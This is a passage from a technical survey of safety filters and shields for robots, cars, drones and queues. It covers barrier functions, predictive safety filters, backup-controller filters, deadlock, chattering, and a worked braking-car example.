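where f now gives the rate at which the state changes. H is the best rate of change of V that the controller can secure. The solver adds Δt·H to the stored value and, if the result exceeds c(x), replaces it with c(x). It repeats this until the values settle. The gradient ∇V also shows which action increases the margin fastest, so the solution supplies a fallback controller along with the set.

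The main difficulty is the size of the grid. With 50 points per variable, a two-variable system needs 2,500 stored values. Six variables need 15.6 billion, or about 125 gigabytes at eight bytes each, and a seventh raises that to more than six terabytes. The 13 variables that describe some drone models would need about 10²² values. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables and notes that even small problems take seconds to minutes. Each solution also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot that finds a new obstacle would need a new computation.

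Some problems have structure that simplifies the computation. If a system splits into parts that barely interact, a solver can treat them separately. If safety depends only on a robot's position and speed relative to a moving obstacle, one solution covers every obstacle of the same kind.

Another option is to fix the controller in advance. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) does this for robot motions learned from human demonstrations. With no choice of action to maximise over, the value of a state is the smallest margin along a single simulated run. The simulation can stop early if the motion provably settles near a target that is clear of obstacles. The method needs no grid, but its set is the largest *forward* invariant set for that one controller, and the model has no disturbances. For a shield, the natural controller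 to fix is the fallback. Simulating a full stop from every state of the car gives d − v²/(2b) again, because full braking happens to be the best possible action.

### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* h describes the safe set through its sign: h(x) ≥ 0 inside and h(x) < 0 outside. Write ḣ(x, u) for the rate at which h changes when the system is in state x and takes action u. In continuous time and without disturbances, the condition on h is

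max over u ∈ U of ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

for every x in the set. Here α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, most simply α(h) = γh for a constant γ > 0. If γ is 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second and a margin of 1 metre by at most 1 metre per second. The margin then decays no faster than an exponential curve and never becomes negative. At the edge of the set, where h = 0, the inequality turns into Nagumo's condition. Further inside, it stops the system from rushing towards the edge. (A shield can impose the inequality on a proposed action by solving a small optimisation problem at every step.)

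For the car, h = d − v²/(2b) works, because full braking keeps it constant. γ determines how early the shield intervenes but does not change the safe set. Coasting at 20 m/s reduces h by 20 metres per second. With γ = 1, the shield allows this only while h is at least 20 metres, which means the car is at least 60 metres from the line. With γ = 10, the shield allows coasting until the car is 42 metres from the line.

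This h is also the value function V of the previous method. From any state in the maximal safe set, some action keeps V from falling, so V satisfies the barrier condition wherever it has a gradient. Derajić calls it only a candidate because value functions often have kinks. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for systems whose motion depends linearly on the action, both methods reduce to one linear inequality that separates acceptable actions from the rest. The two versions differ only in the extra term α(h) in the barrier version.

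The barrier condition can be checked one state at a time, without simulating the future. But someone has to supply h, and the obvious choice often fails.

### When the brakes are too weak for the barrier

The obvious barrier function for a car, the distance h = d, changes at rate −v, which does not depend on the acceleration the controller chooses. The controller's action therefore cannot affect whether the barrier condition holds at that moment.

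Engineers commonly repair this by building a second function from the first. To enforce −v ≥ −γd, they define h₂ = γd − v and keep it non-negative. Its rate of change is −γv − a, which the controller can influence. With γ = 1 per second, the new set contains every state in which the distance in metres is at least the speed in metres per second. A car travelling at 20 m/s with 20 metres left is on the edge of this set, where the condition requires braking at 20 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². No available action satisfies the inequality, so the shield's optimisation problem has no solution. The set is not invariant, because a car at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop with these brakes.

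A smaller γ can make the repair work. With γ = ¼ and a top speed of 20 m/s, the required braking never exceeds 5 m/s², so the set is controlled invariant. But the car must keep 80 metres away at 20 m/s, twice as far as necessary.

Adjusting α does not help. In *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues recommend checking, before any tuning, that at every state on the edge of the set some available action makes ḣ ≥ 0. The choice of α does not affect this test, because α(0) = 0. They criticise methods that make α steeper during operation whenever the optimisation problem has no solution. Suppose the car is 25 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s, with γ = 1 in the definition of h₂. Then h₂ = 5, and full braking satisfies ḣ₂ ≥ −3h₂, so a filter that raises the factor to 3 will find a permitted action, but the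 car will still crash.

Another common remedy is to allow the optimisation to violate the inequality at a penalty. The optimisation then always produces an action, but as Derajić notes, the invariance guarantee holds only while the violation is zero.

The edge test can require a lot of computation. Brunke and colleagues approximate it by sampling states and checking the extreme actions at each one, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state and action variables.

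### A network that fits the data is not yet a certificate

Neural networks are attractive as value or barrier functions because they can represent complicated boundaries without a grid. Training adjusts a network until it does well on sampled states, but doesn't guarantee that it is correct between them. For example, a network might underestimate the car's braking distance at 20 m/s by 3 metres. That error is small on average, but the network then classifies a car at 38 metres as safe when the car can no longer stop.

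A suitable network design can rule out some errors. Derajić trains networks to predict only the difference between the present margin and the safety value, and forces this prediction to be non-negative. For the car, this difference is the braking distance. The estimated value can then never exceed the present margin, so even a badly trained network cannot classify a state inside a known obstacle as safe, though it can still get the braking distance wrong.

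Derajić also trains networks for systems with up to 13 state variables, well beyond what grid solvers can handle. Instead of using a grid, he samples states, searches over sequences of extreme actions from each, and records the best margin found. The resulting networks are barrier candidates, which he assesses with simulated runs because there is no exact solution to compare them with. Training on samples can also fail. For systems with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports that pre-training alone did not produce a valid certificate.

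To turn a candidate into a certificate, a program has to prove the required inequalities for every state in a region. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) work with systems whose controller, if there is one, is already fixed. Their function B, which has the opposite sign to h, must be positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every initial state, and strictly decreasing along the motion wherever it equals zero. A run from an initial state could reach an unsafe one only if B rose through zero, which the last condition makes impossible.

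Most earlier tools reach such a proof by *counterexample-guided training*:

1. Train the network on sampled states.
2. Have a verifier search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and train again.
4. Stop when the verifier proves that no such state exists.

Safety depends only on the final proof, so the training can be as crude as one likes, just as the controller behind a shield can be. But the loop of training and checking may take many rounds, or never finish.

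### Proving an inequality over a whole region

A verifier proves that an inequality holds at infinitely many states by computing bounds that are valid for whole boxes of states, since testing individual points cannot prove this. For example, the inequality to prove might be x² − x + 0.5 > 0 for x between 0 and 1. There, x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so the expression is at least −0.5. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the inequality, so the verifier splits the range. Between 0.25 and 0.5, x² is at least 0.0625 and −x is at least −0.5, so the expression is at least 0.0625 and the inequality holds on that piece. After a few more splits, five pieces cover the whole range, and a positive lower bound on each proves the inequality.

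*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier applies this idea to neural networks. The verifier bounds each non-linear operation in the network above and below with straight lines, then combines these bounds into one linear lower bound for the whole expression. A linear function on a box has its smallest value at a corner, so this value is easy to calculate. If it is positive, the box is verified. If not, the program splits the box and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. Meanwhile, it also searches for counterexamples. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

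Older approaches use a general solver for logical or polynomial constraints. Li and colleagues say that these usually scale poorly because they make little use of parallel hardware, and that some accept only polynomials or particular kinds of network. The newer verifier works on boxes, but an invariant set is rarely a box, so it checks that every state in a surrounding box either lies outside the set or satisfies the inequality. Splitting boxes also takes more computation as variables are added. Halving a box once along each of 10 axes produces 1,024 smaller boxes, and doing so along each of 20 axes produces more than a million.

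Kranzlmüller and colleagues build the bounds into the training, so no separate verifier is needed. Their measure of error covers whole sets of states, and when it reaches zero, the three conditions are proved. They trained ten times from different random starting points on each of 13 benchmark systems with two to nine variables, and every run ended in a proof. On a linear system with eight variables, their method took 1.0 second on average. FOSSIL, a tool that uses counterexamples, took 47.7 seconds on the same system and succeeded in eight of ten runs.

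FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, in one case taking 0.1 seconds against 19, although the paper describes it as consistently slower. The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. The simplest network always succeeded on a four-variable linear system, where the deepest succeeded in only 30 to 50 per cent of runs, but it never succeeded on a two-variable system with exponential terms.

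### Repairing a controller until the proof succeeds

Kresse and colleagues apply the same standard of proof to a learned controller. When their method, ReachECO, cannot find an invariant set that contains the states the controller reaches, it repairs the controller. The controllers divide the state space into cells and assign one action to each, so ReachECO can change the action in one cell without changing the others.

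When a box leads to an unsafe state, the program looks for other actions that would keep it safe. If there are none, the mistake happened earlier, so the program goes back one step and searches again with a longer horizon. It records the states from which it has proved failure unavoidable, the *losing set*, so it never has to examine them again. Repairs for different boxes may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for a combination that satisfies them all. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the program certifies is safe in the model, and that the program always stops, though possibly with the answer "unknown".

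Knowing the losing set in advance removes most of the time needed for verification and repair. In a cruise-control task with a limited range of starting distances, the two steps took 163 seconds on average when the program recorded no losing states. Recording them during the run reduced this to 29 seconds, and supplying the exact losing set, which comes from the same braking formula as for the car, reduced it to 3 seconds. On a larger range of distances, ReachECO took 2 seconds with the exact set supplied, compared with 25 and 1,760 seconds for two methods that retrain the controller on its failures.

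In a car-navigation task, the original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without reaching an unsafe state, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Simulated runs almost never visited several of the repaired regions. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the violation was a rare but real danger or existed only in the enlarged boxes. They also say that their test systems have relatively few dimensions and that scaling up is the most important remaining challenge.

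### What each route assumes, proves and costs

| Route | What it assumes | What it proves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety game | A finite model that includes every possible transition | The maximal safe set of that model | Time in proportion to the size of the model, which grows exponentially with the number of variables |
| Safety value function | Equations of motion and limits on actions and disturbances | The maximal safe set and the margin of each state, up to the solver's numerical error | Memory and time exponential in the number of variables, with a practical limit of about six |
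| Barrier function | Equations of motion and a candidate h | That the set h ≥ 0 is controlled invariant, though it may be far from maximal | Finding h, then checking the condition under the real limits of the actuators |
| Verified neural certificate | A bounded region, and a network that the verifier can handle | The required inequalities at every state in the region | Training and repeated splitting, with no assurance of an answer |

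The numerical error in the second row arises because a grid solver stores approximate values and interpolates between them. A state with a computed value slightly above zero may therefore be unsafe. A strict proof needs a bound on that error or a separate check of the resulting set.

For a system with up to about six variables, a designer can expect to compute something close to the maximal safe set. For larger systems without helpful structure, the designer usually has to choose between a smaller set that has been proven invariant and a larger, learned set that has only been tested. The shield's guarantee requires the proof, so keeping it means using the smaller set, which makes the shield intervene more often.

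## What does the shield do when it overrides the controller?

A shield that rejects a proposed action can replace it in two ways. It can *switch* to a fallback controller, such as full braking, or *project* the proposal by executing the safe action closest to it. Both keep the system in the invariant set, so the safety proof is no reason to prefer one. They differ in how smoothly the machine moves and whether it ever reaches its goal.

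### Switching to the fallback

In a Simplex design, the fallback takes over completely and at once. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with filters that intervene gradually. The switching rule can depend on the controller's proposed action or only on the state. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the fallback takes over if the proposed action would, within the next time step, carry the system out of the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique that checks only the state. The designer shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the state could move in one step, and the shield switches to the fallback whenever the state lies outside the smaller region.

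The two rules can give different results for the braking car. Suppose it travels at 20 m/s, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and makes a decision every tenth of a second. Its margin h = d − v²/(2b) can shrink by about 2.8 m in one step. If the margin is 2 m and the controller proposes coasting, the rule that uses only the state brakes, while the rule that tests the proposal lets the car coast because that is safe. If the controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², both rules brake at 5 m/s², and passengers feel the difference of 7 m/s².

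### Correcting the proposal with a barrier function

A projecting shield changes the proposal only as much as safety requires. With a barrier function h and a proposed action u_prop, it solves this problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_prop‖² over u ∈ U

subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

If the system's motion depends linearly on the action, the constraint is linear and the objective quadratic. This makes the problem a *quadratic program*, which standard solvers handle quickly when it is small. If there is only one constraint and the actuators have no limits, no solver is necessary. The shield leaves a proposed action unchanged if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies it with equality.

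For the car, h changes at the rate −v − va/b, where a is the acceleration. Putting this into the constraint and solving for a gives

a ≤ −b + γbh/v

With h = 2 m, b = 5 m/s² and v = 20 m/s, the car's acceleration can be at most −5 + 0.5γ m/s². If the controller proposes 2 m/s², the shield reduces it to −4.5 m/s² when γ is 1 per second, and to 0 when γ is 10 per second, which lets the car coast. A switching shield would apply −5 m/s² in both cases.

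A larger γ makes the filter more permissive by delaying its intervention, but the computer's decision rate restricts how far a designer can raise γ. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) points out that the inequality certifies an action only at the instant of the decision, while the machine keeps executing that action until the next decision. With γ = 20 and a margin of 1 m, the limit is again zero, so the filter lets the car coast, and the car leaves the safe set before the next decision, just as it did under the continuous boundary check.

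The same paper warns about states in which the action has no immediate effect on h. This happens whenever the car stands still, because ḣ is then zero for every acceleration. If the car stands exactly on the line, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and the filter lets it accelerate. At 2 m/s², it is a centimetre past the line by the next decision. The discrete test from the invariance proof catches both errors because it predicts the state at the end of the step.

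### The smallest correction is not always the best

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares four replacement actions while keeping the rest of the filter fixed. In the simulation, a robot arm carries an object past a charged battery. A conductive object would cause a short circuit if it came close to both terminals at once. The arm is controlled by OpenVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The filter forecasts three steps ahead and rejects movements that bring the object too close. The four replacements are holding still, retreating from the terminals, searching a fixed list for the first acceptable action near the proposal, and projecting onto a barrier constraint.

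Holding still lowered the task completion rate by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, and did not reduce the hazard. The two methods that stay close to the proposal left substantially more hazard than retreating did. Projection also found no valid correction in 9 per cent of its interventions and held still instead. Each comparison used 192 matched episodes, and the ranking was the same for a second version of the network on other tasks.

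These filters check a short geometric forecast and have no proven invariant set, which probably explains part of the result. A minimal correction leaves the object at the edge of the forbidden region, and without invariance there may be no safe action at the next step. A certified invariant set would remove that danger, though retreating would still leave more margin for model errors.

### Planning an escape at every step

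Switching and projection as described so far both need an invariant set that someone has computed in advance, and for large systems the sets that engineers can prove are often small. A *predictive safety filter* enlarges a small set while the machine runs. At every step it looks for a plan of n actions that begins as close as possible to the proposal and ends in a known invariant set T, the *terminal set*:

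minimise ‖u₀ − u_prop‖² over u₀, …, uₙ₋₁

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), with every xᵢ free of failure, every uᵢ ∈ U, and xₙ ∈ T

Here x₀ is the current state. The filter executes only u₀, then plans again from the next state with a new proposal. If a valid plan begins with the proposal, the filter leaves the proposal unchanged.

For the car, T can be as small as the set of states in which it stands still in front of the line, because the filter requires only that the car could get there. But the plan must be long enough for the car to stop. Stopping from 20 m/s takes four seconds, or 40 steps of a tenth of a second. With only 30 steps, the car would have no valid plan at speeds above 15 m/s. The designer can lengthen the plan, which takes more computation, or choose a larger terminal set, such as the states from which the car could stop on a wet road.

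The filter would be useless if it could approve an action and find itself without a valid plan one step later. This cannot happen as long as the model is correct. Suppose the plan at one step is u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ and the filter executes u₀. At the next step, it can take the rest of the old plan and add one action at the end:

u₁, u₂, …, uₙ₋₁, κ(xₙ)

Here κ is a controller that keeps the system in T. The old plan's remaining states were all free of failure. Its last state was in T, so the additional action, chosen by κ, also ends in T. The new problem therefore has at least one solution, whatever the controller proposes next. By induction, a filter that finds a plan at the start can find one at every later step. Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*.

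It also provides a fallback if the solver finds no new plan in time, since the machine can follow the last valid plan to its end and then let κ take over. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) proves recursive feasibility for systems with bounded disturbances. Its planner replaces each predicted state with the set of all states that the disturbances could produce. Every set must avoid failure, and the last must lie inside T.

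The states that have a valid plan form a controlled invariant set, which is usually much larger than T. Nobody has to compute or store this set, but the machine has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, whereas a filter with a ready-made barrier function only has to evaluate an inequality.

### A miniature race car

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* tested this design on a 1:28-scale car on a track 80 cm wide. The filter ran 80 times per second and planned 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. Its terminal set contained states close to steady driving along the centre line, from which a simple linear controller can follow the track.

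In the first experiment, a person drove with a joystick. The filter left the driver's commands almost unchanged until the driver deliberately failed to steer round corners and swerved towards the wall. It then corrected the steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track for the whole recorded lap. In the second, a neural network learned to imitate an expert controller by driving the real car while the expert labelled the states the network reached. The filter intervened repeatedly in the first round, when the network tried to cut corners, but made almost no major corrections a few rounds later.

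The experiments show that the optimisation can run fast enough for a car near the limits of its tyres, but the guarantee behind them is weaker than the theory suggests. So that the solver always returned an answer, the designers let it violate the track limits and the terminal condition at a penalty. They checked the invariance of the terminal set with a numerical search from 1,000 random starting points, which found no violation but is not a proof. Even in theory, the invariance holds only on stretches of constant curvature and does not strictly cover the transitions between them.

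### When the answer comes too late

*Physical AI* cautions that the guarantees of predictive filters hold only if the optimisation finishes in time, and do not cover arbitrary solver failures. The usual answer is to make every plan end somewhere safe, so that a late result does no harm. In *Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (2019), the planner has a fixed time to compute each plan, which starts from where the drone is predicted to be when that time is up. If the planner finds no safe plan, the drone continues on its previous one, which ends in a stationary hover.

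A fixed time limit is awkward when a robot consults a language model, because response times vary widely. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026) has the robot compute the latest moment it can still brake safely, accounting for errors in its model and the growing uncertainty about where pedestrians will walk. The robot brakes at that moment unless a new plan has passed the same check. The safety argument therefore needs no limit on how long the language model takes. But the robot keeps moving while it checks a new plan, so a good plan that arrives just before the deadline may be useless.

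A shield may also have to override the controller with an emergency action because no permitted action exists, even if its solver is fast and reliable. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a filter for simulated adaptive cruise control used its emergency action in 1,224 of 90,000 steps. In 412 of these, a permitted action existed but the solver failed to find it. In the other 812, no action satisfied the constraints, and in 439 of those the car was already violating the required gap to the vehicle ahead. None of the emergency steps was a collision. A faster solver would not have helped in the 812 cases, because the filter's one-step constraints did not ensure that a permitted action would exist at the next step.

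The emergency action has to suit the machine. *Physical AI* gives the example of a legged robot that freezes mid-stride and falls over.

### Chattering

If a controller keeps steering towards a forbidden region, control can alternate rapidly between its commands and the shield's. Suppose a controller steers a drone towards a boundary it must not cross. The shield pushes the drone back, the controller's next command is safe and passes, and the drone returns to the boundary, where the shield pushes it back again. Engineers call this *chattering*. It wears out actuators and can also undermine the safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that the rapid changes may take the system into conditions that the engineers did not cover when they measured its behaviour, so the model's error bounds may no longer hold.

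The racing filter reduces chattering by penalising rapid changes in the command. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues object that this penalty also alters safe commands far from any boundary, for example when a controller changes them quickly on purpose. They propose minimising the corrections over the next M steps instead of only the next one. Their filter simulates the controller's actions over those steps and looks for a plan that stays close to all of them. It therefore starts to slow the drone before the boundary, when a small correction is enough.

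They tested the method on a small quadrotor following a path that went beyond its permitted range, with five flights for each filter. The average results were:

| Filter | Size of command changes (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – |
| Next step only | 30.26 | 0.46 | 76 |
| Next step, with a penalty on rapid changes | 15.86 | 0.44 | 299 |
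| Ten steps | 6.18 | 0.30 | 194 |

The drone's oscillation near the boundary shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The ten-step filter intervened more than twice as often as the ordinary one, but more gently, so a filter that intervenes less often does not necessarily disturb the controller less. In simulation, looking ten steps ahead increased the computing time by about 60 per cent. The method also has to query the controller about states that have not occurred yet, which is impossible when the controller is a human pilot.

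### Safe but stuck

Projection can stop a machine permanently. For example, a robot's controller might always propose moving straight towards a goal on the other side of a round pillar. If the robot reaches the pillar exactly opposite the goal, the proposed velocity points straight into the pillar. The nearest safe velocity is zero, so the robot stops, and it stays there because neither the state nor the proposal changes. Engineers call this *deadlock*, and the point where it happens is an *equilibrium* created by the filter.

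In this simple case the equilibrium is unstable. A robot slightly to one side keeps some sideways velocity after the correction and slides round the pillar, so almost no starting point leads to deadlock. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada showed in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) that the equilibrium can also be stable and attract the robot from a region around it, even in a linear system with a single convex obstacle. They extended the quadratic program so that it avoids equilibria on the boundary.

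*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) instead changes the controller, training it together with the filter. In an example with one round obstacle, some starting points led to deadlock before training, but every simulated run reached the goal afterwards. An unstable equilibrium apparently remained on the obstacle's edge. According to earlier theory cited in the paper, a linear controller behind such a filter can do no better. For linear systems with a straight safety boundary, *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) works out where the filter creates unwanted equilibria, so a designer can check for them before building anything.

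### Safe but drifting away

A filter can also make a stable system unstable. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, study about the simplest case where this can happen, with two state variables, one straight safety boundary, and a linear controller that settles at its target without the filter. They show that the filtered system can oscillate or move away without limit while remaining safe.

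Their standard form describes a weight on a damped spring, with position q and velocity v. Suppose the safety rule is v ≥ q/2 − 1. The weight's resting point, q = 0 and v = 0, satisfies the rule. But at q = 4 the rule requires an outward velocity of at least 1, and the required velocity increases as the weight moves farther out. No controller can bring the weight back from any position beyond 2 without breaking the rule, so the filter keeps it moving outward forever while meeting the safety specification.

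For starting points closer in, the outcome depends on the filter's γ. With light damping (a damping ratio of 0.1), the threshold is about 0.3 times the spring's natural frequency. Below it, the weight returns only from starting points inside a closed loop around the target. Above it, the loop opens up, but the weight still never returns from some starting points. Kiss and colleagues also prove that if the boundary is level or slopes the other way, so that the rule never forces the weight outward, the weight returns to rest from every starting point for every positive γ.

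The braking car's shield leaves stability to the controller, which may be enough for a car with a competent driver. Where it is not, *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint to the predictive filter that keeps each plan's total cost below a bound. The cost measures how far the plan's states and actions are from the target. After each step, the filter lowers the bound to the cost of the last plan minus a fraction ζ of the cost of the step just executed.

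The argument for recursive feasibility still works. With a suitable terminal controller and terminal cost, the shifted plan's cost is at most the old plan's cost minus the full cost of the executed step, so the shifted plan satisfies the new bound for any ζ up to 1. Because the cost keeps falling, the system has to approach the target whatever the controller proposes. A larger ζ forces faster progress but gives the controller less freedom. A stricter bound that depends on the current state also prevents the system from leaving the target after reaching it.

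Milios and colleagues demonstrate the filter on a simulated car that changes lanes twice with a human driver's steering. The filter needs a target or a reference path, which a robot exploring a building may not have.

### Three ways to use a fallback controller

Many designers have a good fallback controller but no formula for its recoverable region. Three kinds of filter instead simulate the fallback from the present or a predicted state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares them by their *filter-inactive sets*, the states in which each filter leaves the controller's action unchanged.

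A *backup barrier function* is the smallest safety margin along the fallback's simulated path, including the margin by which the path ends inside a terminal set. For the car, whose fallback is full braking, it equals d − v²/(2b), the barrier function used above. The filter then solves a quadratic program to correct the controller's proposed action, and executes the corrected action rather than the fallback.

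The shield in *Model predictive shielding* simulates the controller for one decision interval and the fallback after that. If this path avoids failure and ends in the terminal set, the controller stays in command. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

*Gatekeeper* runs the same test for many possible switching times and chooses the latest one that passes. The controller stays in command if any future switching time passes the test.

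Searching for later switching times doesn't help the braking car. No action can increase the car's margin as it approaches the wall, so if braking at the next decision is too late, braking after that will be too. The search helps when the fallback is not the best way to stay safe. For example, suppose a robot in a corridor is closer to the exit than to the alcove where its fallback would take it. An approaching vehicle may leave too little time to return to the alcove but enough to reach the exit. Model predictive shielding rejects the controller's plan to go on because the fallback would fail if it started at the next decision. Gatekeeper can accept the plan because the fallback can start once the robot reaches the exit, and then it only has to keep the robot there.

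Kim and colleagues prove two inclusions. Write I for a filter-inactive set and S for the set of states from which the fallback succeeds if it starts immediately. The first inclusion is

I(model predictive shielding) ⊆ I(gatekeeper)

It holds because the single switching time that model predictive shielding tests is one of those that gatekeeper tests. The second is

interior of I(backup barrier) ⊆ I(gatekeeper)

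where "interior" means states whose neighbours in S also belong to the inactive set. From such a state, the barrier filter does nothing for at least a short time. The controller's own motion therefore stays in S during that time, and the fallback would succeed from wherever it has got to. So there is a switching time that passes gatekeeper's test. At the edge of the inactive set, the barrier filter may have to intervene immediately, so the proof does not extend to the whole set.

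The second inclusion assumes that gatekeeper can test every switching time, however short. In practice, the program tests only multiples of the decision interval, so it can miss one in between. If the search covers too short a time or its steps are too coarse, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

### How the three filters performed

Kim and colleagues simulated two tasks. In the first, called reach-avoid, a robot must get through a corridor to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly comes through at twice the robot's top speed, and the fallback drives the robot into a side pocket. In the second, a car drives along a clear highway lane with a moving obstacle in the next lane, and the fallback changes to an empty lane farther over. The table shows how often the original controller stayed in control.

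| Task | Filter | Steps under the original controller | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid | Backup barrier | 28.8% | no | 10.33 ms |
| Reach-avoid | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.31 ms |
| Reach-avoid | Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 ms |
| Highway | Backup barrier | 60.8% | yes | 27.90 ms |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.64 ms |
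| Highway | Gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.63 ms |

In the corridor, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so the robot never got through. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket for the obstacle's first pass and then drove to the goal. On the highway, the first two filters changed lanes although the car's own lane was clear. Testing the switching times in parallel reduced gatekeeper's computing time in the corridor to 1.30 ms.

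The figures are averages over only five trials per task, with random starting conditions for the robot or car. In both scenarios the fallback interferes with the task, and searching for a later switch should help most in such cases. The choice of scenario therefore affects the size of the advantage, though not the inclusions. The measure also puts the backup barrier filter at a disadvantage, because it counts a slight correction as much as a complete takeover. Dimitra Panagou, one of the paper's authors, is one of gatekeeper's developers.

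Gatekeeper's permissiveness also depends more on prediction. It certified an average of six seconds under the original controller in both tasks, while model predictive shielding checks only one decision interval before the fallback starts. A real vehicle would need a forecast of the obstacle's movements that stays valid through those six seconds and the fallback manoeuvre that follows.

### Handing command back

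After switching to the fallback, the shield also needs a rule for switching back. Model predictive shielding returns control as soon as the controller's proposal passes the shield's test. This is safe, but the controller may immediately head for the same boundary again, so that the controller and the fallback alternate, as in chattering. The early Simplex designs concentrated on the switch to the fallback, and *Neural Simplex Architecture* presents a condition for switching back as new.

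A common remedy is *hysteresis*, a stricter threshold for handing command back than for taking it away. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) applies it to fallback controllers whose safe regions are ellipsoids. It uses an energy-like Lyapunov function to measure how far the system is from the fallback's target. The main controller regains command only when this function falls below a set fraction of its value at the ellipsoid's edge, so the system is already some distance inside the safe region.

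Hysteresis works only if the fallback moves the system away from the boundary. Full braking does not do this for the car, because it keeps h constant until the car stops. Suppose the shield takes over at a margin of 2 m and returns control only at 5 m. The car then stops 2 m from the line and stays there, since its margin never reaches 5 m. For hysteresis to work, the car needs a fallback that also reverses away from the wall.

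## How can a drainability condition protect a queue?

A queue usually fails gradually, by growing until customers wait too long or the buffer overflows. The amount of waiting work is the *backlog*, and its change over one step is the *drift*. A queue is *drainable* if a large backlog is certain to shrink at some minimum rate. If the incoming work is fixed, drainability only requires enough service capacity. This condition is harder to ensure when the controller also influences how much work arrives, for example by setting a price.

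### How a learner can lose control of a queue

*Q-learning* is a standard reinforcement learning method that keeps a table with an estimated long-run cost for every pair of state and action, and updates an entry after each visit to that pair. The classical proof that it finds the best policy assumes finitely many states, but a queue without a size limit has infinitely many. *On the instability of local learning algorithms* (Ayesta, Foss and colleagues, 2025) proves that Q-learning can let such queues grow forever, even when a simple fixed rule would keep them short.

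In one example, a single server handles two queues. While both contain jobs, the server works more slowly than new jobs arrive, but once one queue is empty, it works fast enough to keep up. If the server always favours the same queue, it soon empties that queue and reaches the faster rate, but if it alternates, it may never empty either, and both grow. A Q-learner chooses more or less at random at every combination of queue lengths it has not seen before. Growing queues keep producing new combinations, so the learner may never return to the states it has learned about.

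The theorem covers a range of initial action probabilities and a cost that depends only on changes in queue length. Ayesta and colleagues also used 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps to simulate a related problem in which a dispatcher sends each job to one of two servers. The queues kept growing under four versions of Q-learning, including some that the theorem doesn't cover, while a fixed rule kept them stable. A test that caps the backlog can hide this failure. If the simulator restarts whenever the backlog reaches 50, the learner keeps revisiting a finite set of states.

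### A cloud platform that sets its own demand

*A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling* (Yan, Yorulmaz and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that rents out graphics processors (GPUs). In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and followers respond. Here the platform leads by choosing a price P and a capacity target at every step. Its tenants follow by deciding how much work to submit, based on the price and a measure of congestion.

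With backlog Q and running capacity S, the congestion signal is

D = Q/(Sμ + 0.1)

where μ is the work that one unit of capacity completes per step, set to 0.8 in the experiments. The signal is roughly the number of steps needed to clear the backlog. A tenant of type k submits work at the rate λ that maximises

wₖ log(1 + λ) − (P + δₖD)λ

The weight wₖ says how much the tenant values computing, and δₖ how much it minds delay. Setting the derivative to zero gives

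λₖ = wₖ/(P + δₖD) − 1

or zero if this is negative. A higher price reduces every tenant's demand, but delay has no effect on a tenant with δₖ = 0. Such a tenant might be running large batch jobs that can finish at any time.

Total demand Λ is the average of these rates, weighted by each type's share of the population. The backlog then follows

Qₜ₊₁ = max{0, Qₜ + Λ − Sμ}

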